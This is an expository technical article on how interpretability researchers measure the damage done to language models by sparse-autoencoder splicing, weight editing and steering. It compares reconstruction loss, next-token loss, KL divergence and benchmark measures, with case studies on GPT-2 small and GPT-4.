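# Measuring what it costs a language model to have its internal representations altered

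## Interventions inside a model and four ways to count their cost

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model turns each token of the text into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called an activation, and every layer computes a new one. Researchers often intervene by changing activations, or the weights that produce them, and then running the rest of the model as usual. They may want to find out what a part of the model does, correct a false fact, or make a chatbot less biased. These interventions usually make the model worse at something the researchers didn't mean to change, and how much worse depends a good deal on what they measure.

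### Three ways to alter a model

Most language models today are transformers, whose layers all work on one running vector per token, the residual stream. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes out the arithmetic. If h is the residual stream on arrival at a layer, the layer adds the output of its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of its MLP, a small network that handles each token separately:

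h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. A change at layer 10 therefore reaches the output both directly and through everything the later layers compute from the changed vector. The second route makes the damage hard to predict from the size of the change alone.

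Splicing replaces the activation with an approximation of it. The approximation usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that interpretability researchers train to break an activation into parts with a recognizable meaning. In its basic form it consists of two equations:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and a and b are vectors, all learned from data. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The list z has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, often tens of thousands, and nearly all entries are zero for any given token. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the fixed vector b. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction and the second,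 weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. Splicing replaces h with ĥ at the chosen layer and runs the remaining layers on it.

Model editing changes weights instead. A matrix W inside an MLP turns an input vector k into the output Wk. To make the model state a new fact, the editor takes the input k₀ that the fact's subject produces and looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k₀ equals the output the new fact requires. But the edited matrix also applies to every other input k, shifting each output by Δk. In the simplest kind of edit, Δ is the product of a column u and a row wᵀ, so the shift is u multiplied by the dot product of w and k, which is zero only when k is at right angles to w.

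Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula:

h ← h + αd

Here d may be a column of an SAE's D, or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, and α is the steering strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on steering with SAE features, explains that a positive α amplifies whatever d represents and a negative α suppresses it.

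### Dropping the error term or adding it back

An SAE never reconstructs an activation h perfectly. The difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ is the error term, e = h − ĥ. A splice replaces h with ĥ, so any damage that follows comes from losing e.

Things become less obvious when someone uses an SAE to steer. Suppose a researcher fixes the strength of feature i at a value c, where the SAE had computed zᵢ. The reconstruction moves by (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of the feature. If the researcher now adds the error term back, the altered activation is

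h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

which is ordinary steering, with a strength that varies from token to token. If the researcher leaves the error term out, the altered activation is

h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ − e

and the model suffers two interventions at once. Setting c equal to zᵢ makes the difference plain. With the error term added back nothing has changed and the cost is zero, while without it the full cost of the splice remains, though no one has steered anything.

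The remainder can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the error term could account for up to 35%. When they steered the model, they fixed the value of one feature and left the error unchanged. The experiments in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also keep the error term in every intervention. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by taking only the feature's direction from the SAE and never passing the activation through it.

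Experimenters still differ on whether to add the SAE's error back. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, adds it back in some tests to keep a "potentially large and destabilizing" term from spoiling the result. It leaves the error out of another test, which swaps facts about one city for facts about another, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The error may lower the score because it still carries information about the first city. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who wants to know the cost of steering has to check which one the experimenters made.

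### Reconstruction loss

The cheapest cost to measure is the distance between the activation and what replaced it. Its plainest form is the mean squared error, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many tokens. The raw figure means little by itself, since activations in one model can be far longer than in another. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, worked with four models of between one and two billion parameters whose typical activations differed in length by three orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore divide by a baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the average activation h̄. Summed over tokens, this gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

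FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means a reconstruction no better than predicting the mean activation. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. Some papers normalize differently. Mendoza-Smith, for example, reports ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖, which uses unsquared norms and doesn't subtract the mean. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking each paper's formula.

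Reconstruction loss takes little compute because the layers after the chosen one never have to run. One pass through the model up to that layer produces the activations, which can be saved to disk and reused for every later comparison. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes the squared error, which is computed directly from the activations, from the measures in the next section, which need the downstream layers. Mendoza-Smith collected 210,000 activations from a small model in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor.

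Squared error is convenient, but it treats errors of the same size equally whatever their direction, even though the later layers may depend heavily on one direction and hardly at all on another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example from work by Dan Braun and colleagues. An ordinary SAE had used 593 features for a cluster around one direction in which activations varied a great deal. When the researchers replaced the activation along that direction with values from other texts, the model's output barely changed, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output, and also the later activations, used two features there. Most of the ordinary SAE's 593 features reduced squared error, as they were trained to do, but the added accuracy made almost no difference to the model's output.

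The distance between the old and new activation is just as easy to compute for an edit or a steering vector, but it is even less informative because the researcher chooses it. For steering, the distance is α‖d‖, so a steering vector of length zero would score best in every comparison.

### Next-token loss

The second cost asks how well the altered model predicts text. Cross-entropy, the quantity that language models learn to minimize in their first phase of training, is the average of −ln p(x) over a text, where x is the token that actually comes next and p(x) is the probability that the model gave it. The unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half loses 0.69 nats on it. The cost of an intervention is the change:

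ΔCE = loss of the altered model − loss of the original model

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing.

It is hard to tell whether a change of 0.2 nats is large or small, so many papers on SAEs convert it into loss recovered. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes calculating this from three runs over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the splice, and one with the activation set to zero.

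loss recovered = (loss zeroed − loss spliced) / (loss zeroed − loss original)

Loss recovered can be close to 100% even when the spliced model is seriously worse than the original. For example, if the original model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the zeroed activation 12.0, and the spliced model 3.3, loss recovered is 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7%, but perplexity rises 35%, from 20.1 to 27.1.

Both figures are right. The score equals 1 − ΔCE / (loss zeroed − loss original), so a very high zeroed loss makes the denominator large and almost any splice look good. The zeroed loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would get by assigning every token the same probability. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers wrote to it, and the later layers then make confident predictions from a vector unlike any in training. For this reason, Gao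 and colleagues warn that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behavior very poorly can get a high score.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In Mendoza-Smith's tests on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the original loss was 3.44 and the loss with one layer zeroed was 12.73. A standard SAE recovered 94.7% of the difference, so splicing it in added about 0.49 nats, which raises perplexity by more than 60%. At a later layer of the same model, the standard SAE scored below zero, meaning its reconstruction raised the loss more than a vector of zeros did.

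Zero is only one possible baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for the model and lists alternatives, including the average activation, the activation from another input, and the constant that does the least harm. Ognev and colleagues use the average, as does *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). If the average activation gave a loss of 6.0 in the invented example, the same splice would recover 90% instead of 96.7%. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking of several SAEs at one layer of one model, since they share it. But the score's dependence on the baseline makes it, unlike ΔCE in nats, a poor guide to how much damage a splice has done and an unreliable way to compare layers, models or papers.

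It has another one, though. Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the token that happened to come next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution. With p for the original model's probabilities and q for those of the altered model, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

summed over every token x in the vocabulary and then averaged over positions in the text. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it can never be negative. ΔCE can.

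In a second invented example, only two tokens are possible at some point in a text. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the altered model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and the first token occurs. The loss falls by 0.154 nats, from −ln 0.6 to −ln 0.7, so the intervention appears to have improved the model. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats, which means the intervention has moved the model's predictions slightly away from the original ones, whichever token occurs.

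If the second token had occurred, the loss would have risen by 0.288. If the text follows the original model's own distribution, the first token occurs 60% of the time and the average change in loss is 0.6 × (−0.154) + 0.4 × 0.288 = 0.023, which is exactly the KL divergence. In general, the average ΔCE is Σ r(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)), where r(x) is how often each token actually occurs. This equals KL(p‖q) when r equals p, but the two may differ for any other r. If the first token occurs 70% of the time, the altered model predicts better and the loss falls by 0.022 on average, while the KL divergence is still 0.023. At about 65%, the average change in loss is nearly zero. Human text does not follow any model's distribution exactly, so lower loss at some tokens can offset higher loss at others in the average ΔCE, whereas KL divergence counts both changes as distance.

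Which of the two measures is better depends on what counts as damage. Someone who wants the altered model to stand in for the original, mistakes included, has reason to prefer KL divergence. Some of that divergence may come from probability shifting among tokens that were never going to matter, though KL gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability. Some papers also convert KL into a score that is 1 for a perfect splice and 0 for a zeroed activation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − KL(original‖spliced) / KL(original‖zeroed). This score has the same problem with its baseline.

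Ognev and colleagues report variance explained, loss recovered and KL divergence for the same splices, and the best dictionary sometimes depends on the measure. They compared several dictionaries that each serve more than one language model. On Qwen3-1.7B, a universal SAE explained more of the variance than a crosscoder (76.0% against 67.9%), but splicing in the crosscoder recovered more of the loss (94.2% against 92.5%) and gave a lower KL divergence (0.477 against 0.503). On Gemma-3-1B, the gap in variance explained was wider, and the crosscoder did much worse on all three measures.

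Measuring next-token loss requires full runs of the model, but only on existing text, and the results need no grading. Karvonen and colleagues used 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens. Their basic measurements, which include loss recovered and KL divergence, took about nine minutes per SAE for a two-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

This kind of measurement can miss two kinds of errors. It averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model could mispredict the few that determine whether an answer is correct with little effect on the mean. It also scores each prediction on text that someone else wrote. An altered model that talks to a user has to continue from its own words, so one bad token can lead to another.

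### Benchmark capability and behavioral side effects

Benchmarks come closer to what users notice. The cost here is a drop in accuracy:

ΔAcc = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the altered model

on questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, which cover school and university subjects, or the word problems of GSM8K. When Anthropic studied the steering of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, it took accuracy on MMLU as a proxy for the model's capabilities.

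A multiple-choice question takes little more than one run of the model, while a GSM8K problem is slower because the model must write a whole solution one token at a time. Accuracy also misses some changes. A right answer whose probability has dropped from 90% to 40% still counts as right if no other option is more likely. If the altered model gets fifty questions wrong that it used to get right, and fifty right that it used to get wrong, accuracy stays the same. Chance adds noise, and a score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A benchmark can't detect the loss of a skill its questions don't require, so a model can keep its MMLU score and lose the ability to write a coherent page.

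The last cost takes in changes in conduct. Let bⱼ be the rate at which a model shows some behavior j, for instance refusing harmless requests or agreeing with a user's false claim. Then the side effect is

Δbⱼ = bⱼ(altered) − bⱼ(original)

for every behavior j other than the one that the intervention was meant to change. Model editing has its own version in locality, the share of chosen unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same after the edit. SAEBench contains two tests in this spirit. In one, the intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan, and the test checks whether the model still has Parisians speaking French. The other suppresses features linked to dangerous biology, and counts how far accuracy falls on questions about that subject while other categories of MMLU hold up.

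These checks take the most work of the four. The test with Paris took Karvonen and colleagues 45 minutes per SAE, five times as long as the basic measurements, plus another 45 minutes of preparation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ran the same suite on a nine-billion-parameter model with faster hardware and reported 40 minutes for the test and 11 for the basic measurements. Behaviors such as flattery or needless refusal take still more work to test, because the model has to write full replies and a person or a second model has to judge them, which introduces further errors. The measure also misses any behavior that nobody put on the list, and when an intervention reaches every later layer, there is no clear point at which the list is complete.

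Few teams have the resources to take all four measurements after every change, and many report only the first or second. That is reasonable if the easier measurements roughly predict the results of the harder ones. In each of the eight cases that follow, researchers took at least two of these measurements on the same altered model, so we can check whether the easier one predicted the harder one.

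## GPT-2 small: reconstruction errors that cost more than random errors of the same size

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, used it to test how well reconstruction loss predicts the damage from a splice. He used published SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained, one for each layer of the residual stream, each with 32 features per activation dimension. He ran the test on about two million tokens of text.

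### Same distance, different damage

For each token, Gurnee computed the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and measured its distance from the original activation, ε = ‖h − ĥ‖. Then he picked a random point at the same distance:

h_random = h + εu

Here u is a unit vector equally likely to point in any direction. In one run he replaced h with ĥ, and in another he replaced it with the random point. In both runs he did this at every token but at only one layer, and he compared the predictions with those of the unaltered model.

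The two substitutes have the same squared error by construction, and so the same reconstruction loss, but the reconstruction affected the model much more. In the residual stream, it caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random point did, depending on the layer, and the average rise in next-token loss was two to four times as high. The gap appeared at every layer. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upward, so a few extreme tokens don't explain the gap.

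Gurnee repeated the test with SAEs on attention outputs and found a smaller ratio, between 0.9 and 1.7. He had expected this because an SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have added, while one on an attention output replaces only a single layer's contribution.

The harm came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length. The penalty λ‖z‖₁ in SAE training pushes feature strengths down, so reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals. To test whether this mattered, Gurnee shortened the original activation to the length of the reconstruction while keeping its direction, and the KL divergence was almost zero. When he stretched the reconstruction to the original length, the damage was slightly greater than before. Random vectors at the same angle to the original activation as the reconstruction caused only about as much damage as the random points.

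Another possible explanation was that SAE errors accumulate across tokens. When every token in a text is altered, these errors may resemble one another and add up in later layers, whereas independent random errors would tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee altered only one token in each text. The KL divergence fell for all substitutes, but at that token it was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for the random point.

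The gap between the harm done by reconstruction errors and by random errors varies widely around its average. Gurnee drew 500 random points around single activations at layer 6 and compared the reconstruction with them. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, while others did far more than the 500 points would suggest. A token's rarity didn't predict its gap. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have large gaps at the others, so some tokens in context seem to be hard for all these SAEs.

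### Why equal distance need not mean equal damage

For small errors, the damage has a simple approximate form. If we choose the axes of the activation space suitably, then

KL ≈ ½ (f₁e₁² + f₂e₂² + … + fₙeₙ²)

where eᵢ is the size of the error along axis i, and fᵢ is the sensitivity of the model's output to changes along that axis. The squared distance ε² is the same sum without the sensitivities. A random error spreads ε² evenly over all n axes, so on average it costs ½ε² times the mean sensitivity. An error of the same length that falls mostly on sensitive axes costs more.

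Gurnee suggested an explanation of this sort. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which real activations occupy only 500, and the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random error's squared length would then fall in those other 500. If the SAE's error stayed within the dimensions that real activations occupy, and the model were equally sensitive to all of them, it would do twice as much damage as a random error of the same size. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 in GPT-2 small would require the model to respond to only about 170 of its 768 dimensions.

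This is a simplification, since sensitivity varies gradually and the approximation holds only for small errors. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested larger errors in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. When they rotated real activations of GPT-2 small toward random vectors, the KL divergence barely changed for roughly the first 40 degrees. When they rotated artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, the output began to change immediately.

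The proposed explanation is that later layers correct small errors. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions has to let the features' directions overlap. This creates constant low-level interference, which later layers may have learned to suppress. A random error resembles this interference because it changes thousands of features by a tiny amount each. An error concentrated in a few features is more likely to exceed the threshold below which later layers suppress it. SAE errors could easily be of this kind, for instance when the SAE leaves out a feature entirely.

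*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) complicates this account. The experimenters built artificial activations from SAE features, matching statistical and geometric properties of the features in real activations. These came closer to real activations than cruder imitations did, but they still lacked the plateaus, so the sum of features was missing something in real activations that affects the later layers.

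### A more realistic random error

If GPT-2 small responds weakly to most directions, then a uniformly random error is an unusually gentle one, and Gurnee's ratio may say more about the baseline than about SAEs. Heimersheim and Mendel had already found that uniformly random directions affected the output much less than random directions with the mean and covariance of real activations. (Covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction and which dimensions vary together.)

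But their own baseline had a flaw. They moved from h toward another activation a, in the direction a − h. This adds a but also removes h, and removing what the model had computed also harms its performance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the post saying that this problem makes him less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected the flaw by taking the difference between two activations that have nothing to do with the token in question:

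d = a₁ − a₂

In one version a₁ and a₂ are random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. In the other they are real activations from elsewhere in the data. The experimenters then reran Gurnee's comparison with a step of length ε along d. They confirmed his result for uniformly random errors. But both new baselines generally gave a KL divergence much closer to that of the reconstruction. At layer 6 the baseline and reconstruction divergences were nearly the same, whether the SAE used few or many features per token.

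Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the effect "disappears" under the new baseline. This slightly overstates the result of Lee and Heimersheim, who found considerable differences between layers that they could not explain. In a forum version of the work, Daniel Lee (2024) lists the baseline, the SAEs and peculiarities of some layers as possible sources of these differences. Still, the new baseline removes most of the gap, so SAE errors do not appear to be uniquely harmful.

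A new baseline changes the number we divide by, but splicing in the reconstruction still produces the same KL divergence. Doing no more harm than the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length, is also weak evidence that a reconstruction is good. Gurnee's central observation still holds: two substitutes with the same reconstruction loss can differ several-fold in how much they change the model's predictions.

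Engels and colleagues found further evidence that the errors are systematic, using a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They measured how much of the SAE's error could be predicted by a linear function of the original activation. Almost none of a uniformly random error would be predictable this way, but for the SAEs at layer 20, it was possible to predict between 30% and 72% of the variance in the error vector and between 86% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly largely the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers separated the predictable part of the error from the rest, the unpredictable part's share of the added next-token loss was proportional to its size. The two parts differ in structure, but neither seems especially damaging for its length, which fits Lee and Heimersheim's result better than Gurnee's first interpretation of his own.

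### When one direction dominates the score

The uneven shape of activation space also distorts the reconstruction loss. Early layers of language models tend to produce massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. They help attention heads attend to a token where doing so has little effect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect on SAEs in ten models. At the middle layers, a single direction carried about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream, with 97% in GPT-2 small. A uniformly random error in GPT-2 small would have, on average, 1/768 of its squared length along that direction.

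Let w be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. The FVU then splits into two parts:

FVU = w × FVU(dominant) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, because training on squared error heavily penalizes errors there. The first term is therefore close to zero, and the score is approximately the error on everything else multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, so Delisle and Tan's SAE explained 99.96% of the variance in that model even though it left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

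Massive activations also use up the SAE's capacity. These SAEs can use 64 features per token. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 went to features that partly point along the dominant direction. One such feature would do, but training has no reason to prefer it. Take a dominant direction v, a direction u at right angles to it, and two features:

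d₁ = v cos θ + u sin θ

d₂ = v cos θ − u sin θ

The SAE can reconstruct an activation av exactly by giving each feature the strength a / (2 cos θ), because the u parts cancel. This works for any angle θ below 90 degrees and any choice of u, so each training run can arrive at a different set of features with the same reconstruction loss. Deleting d₂ to test its effect then removes half of av and leaves an unwanted (a/2) tan θ along u. The model's loss may jump even though the feature doesn't represent anything in particular. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by the loss that deleting them caused, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

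A small penalty on feature strengths removed most of this arbitrariness in GPT-2. The share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs rose from 6% to 95%. The reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%, so reconstruction loss alone would not have revealed the improvement.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is a bypass. They subtract the activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back before the activation reaches the next layer. The table gives their figures for nine models, with splice cost measured as ΔCE, the rise in next-token loss.

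| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Unexplained, all | Unexplained, rest | Splice cost, standard (nats) | Splice cost, bypass (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
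| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

*The two columns of unexplained variance are for the standard SAE.*

Across the nine models, the fraction of variance an SAE leaves unexplained, which is the usual reconstruction score, barely correlates with how much splicing in the SAE harms the model (rank correlation −0.08). The SAE for Gemma-2-9B leaves 180 times as large a fraction unexplained as the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, yet splicing it in does less harm. Leaving out the dominant direction makes the score less misleading as a measure of reconstruction, but it raises the correlation only to 0.15. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, and the models differ in much besides their SAEs.

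In all nine models, the bypass reduced both the error outside the dominant direction and the increase in loss caused by the splice, but not in proportion. In Pythia-6.9B, the error fell by 1.9% and the loss increase by 10.6%, while in Llama-3.1-8B the error fell by 4.9% and the loss increase by only 3.2%. The loss increase shrank most in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 nats to 0.065. The splice makes that model's perplexity about 12% worse without the bypass and 7% worse with it.

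The bypass carries one extra number per token, the component along the dominant direction. That hardly matters in Qwen-2.5-7B, because an SAE with 63 features plus the bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction. In the three other models that Delisle and Tan tested this way, the same combination kept 68% to 80%.

Many published SAEs avoid most of the problem by rescaling activations or removing extreme ones before training. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the difference depends on whether the errors are measured in the rescaled activations used for training or in the original ones. In one of these SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the total error in the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total error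 in the original ones. Comparisons of reconstruction scores should therefore also consider how the trainers processed the activations beforehand.

### What a good reconstruction score does show

Among SAEs of one design at one layer, a lower reconstruction loss usually goes with a lower next-token loss, and in the next case, GPT-4, the two follow a power law. Many researchers have hoped that a good reconstruction score also shows that the SAE has found the features the model really uses, but nobody can check this in a real model because its true features are unknown.

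Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features occurred often and most rarely, as seems to be the case in language models. They then trained SAEs of four designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

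The difference between TopK and the others is more informative than the low figures, because all four dictionaries had the same reconstruction score, yet TopK contained about five times as many true features as the rest. A rare feature adds little to the total squared error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them with little effect on its reconstruction score. Rarity isn't the only obstacle, though. In an easier test where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close relative that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

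These data are simpler than real activations because the features occur independently of one another. In a different check, on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE random feature directions and kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction throughout training. The restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one. It scored about as well as the normal one when a language model judged how interpretable its features were (0.87 against 0.90) and when the experimenters used it to edit facts (0.73 against 0.72).

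They conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the restricted SAE is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a feature that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with nearly any other direction that training pushes it toward. When the experimenters froze the directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, clearly below the normal SAE's 0.72 to 0.74, so learning the directions does help. But 58% is surprisingly high for random directions, and someone who saw only that score might well conclude that the SAE had found meaningful features.

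For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored each on loss recovered and on more practical tasks, such as detecting a concept with a single feature or removing gender from a classifier that should judge only profession. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, recovered slightly less of the next-token loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they came first on five of the eight metrics when SAEs used between 40 and 200 features per token. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered for every design, but for most designs they made it harder to remove an unwanted concept by deleting a fixed number of features.

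The ranking by loss recovered had some value, since the oldest design, the plain ReLU SAE, came last on it and also did worse than the other designs on most of the practical tasks. A poor score on loss recovered may be a reason to reject a design, but small differences near the top are a bad way to choose one. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is also limited, because their advantage in removing unwanted concepts did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and the tests cover only concepts with labeled data.

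### Training on the downstream effect

If squared error is a poor measure of how much an SAE's reconstruction harms the model's predictions, the SAE can be trained to minimize that harm directly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Dan Braun and colleagues (2024) spliced the SAE into the model during training and minimized the KL divergence between the original predictions and the altered ones. These end-to-end SAEs needed significantly fewer active features per token than ordinary SAEs to preserve the same amount of the model's performance, and fewer features overall. One variant also penalizes errors in the activations of later layers, because the SAE could otherwise produce the right output by sending the computation along a different path from the original one.

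Lee and Heimersheim included these SAEs in their experiments on GPT-2 small and found the reverse of Gurnee's result. The reconstructions lay far from the original activations but caused little KL divergence. When they extended the error in the same direction, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are 82 apart on average. End-to-end training had apparently moved the error into directions that have little effect on the model's output until the error is large.

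That makes for a better SAE if the goal is for the spliced model to predict text well, but it may not if the goal is to learn which features the model uses. When Lee and Heimersheim added single features to activations, features from end-to-end SAEs trained without the penalty on later layers changed the output less than features from ordinary SAEs did. Lee suspects that these end-to-end SAEs reach their low KL divergence partly by exploiting regions of the space that real activations don't occupy. This remains a hypothesis, and the comparison held the number of active features roughly equal, which may be unfair to SAEs that need fewer.

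End-to-end training also takes a lot of compute, since every step requires running the rest of the model. According to *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026), Adam Karvonen's 2025 method recovers much of the benefit with less compute, using a short final phase of training on both KL divergence and squared error. Deshpande's own method does not use the downstream layers in training. It adds a loss term that penalizes the SAE when simple linear predictors newly fitted to the reconstructions make different predictions from those fitted to the original activations.

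Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the extra term used for only one SAE in each pair. The squared errors within each pair differed by at most about 0.3%. The extra term reduced the disagreement between the predictors by about 11%, and it reduced the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text by 1% to 2.6%. Deshpande also tested the spliced models on 2,048 prompts from a standard task in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In all three pairs, the model was less accurate with the SAE trained with the extra term, despite its lower KL divergence, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

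## GPT-4: next-token loss converted into lost training compute

Next-token loss can reveal damage that reconstruction loss misses, but a figure in nats is hard to judge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training compute as a more familiar unit. When they spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the altered model's next-token loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

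Gao and colleagues trained the SAE on residual stream activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens. They didn't have enough compute to train the SAE until it stopped improving, so a longer run would probably have reduced its effect on GPT-4's next-token loss.

### From a loss to a share of compute

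The conversion relies on a scaling law, a curve that describes how a language model's loss falls as its developers spend more compute on training. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute developers use, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is reducible, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute increases.

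The conversion takes three steps. The researcher measures the loss of the spliced model, fits the curve to a family of models trained with different amounts of compute, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the spliced loss. With L₀ and C₀ for the original model's loss and compute, and Lₛ for the spliced loss, the answer is

Cₛ / C₀ = ((Lₛ − E) / (L₀ − E))^(−1/α)

OpenAI was well placed to do this because it had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. But the paper gives neither the spliced loss nor the exponent, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

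The compute estimate depends heavily on the scaling curve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats, of which 1.0 is irreducible, and α is 0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has 10^0.05 = 1.12 times the reducible loss, for a total of 2.12 nats, so a splice that adds 0.12 nats would give the headline figure of 10%. If α is 0.10 instead, the same 2.12 nats corresponds to 1.12^(−10), or about 32% of the compute. If α is 0.05 but 1.5 of the original 2.0 nats are irreducible, the same splice adds 24% to the reducible loss, which corresponds to just over 1% of the compute.

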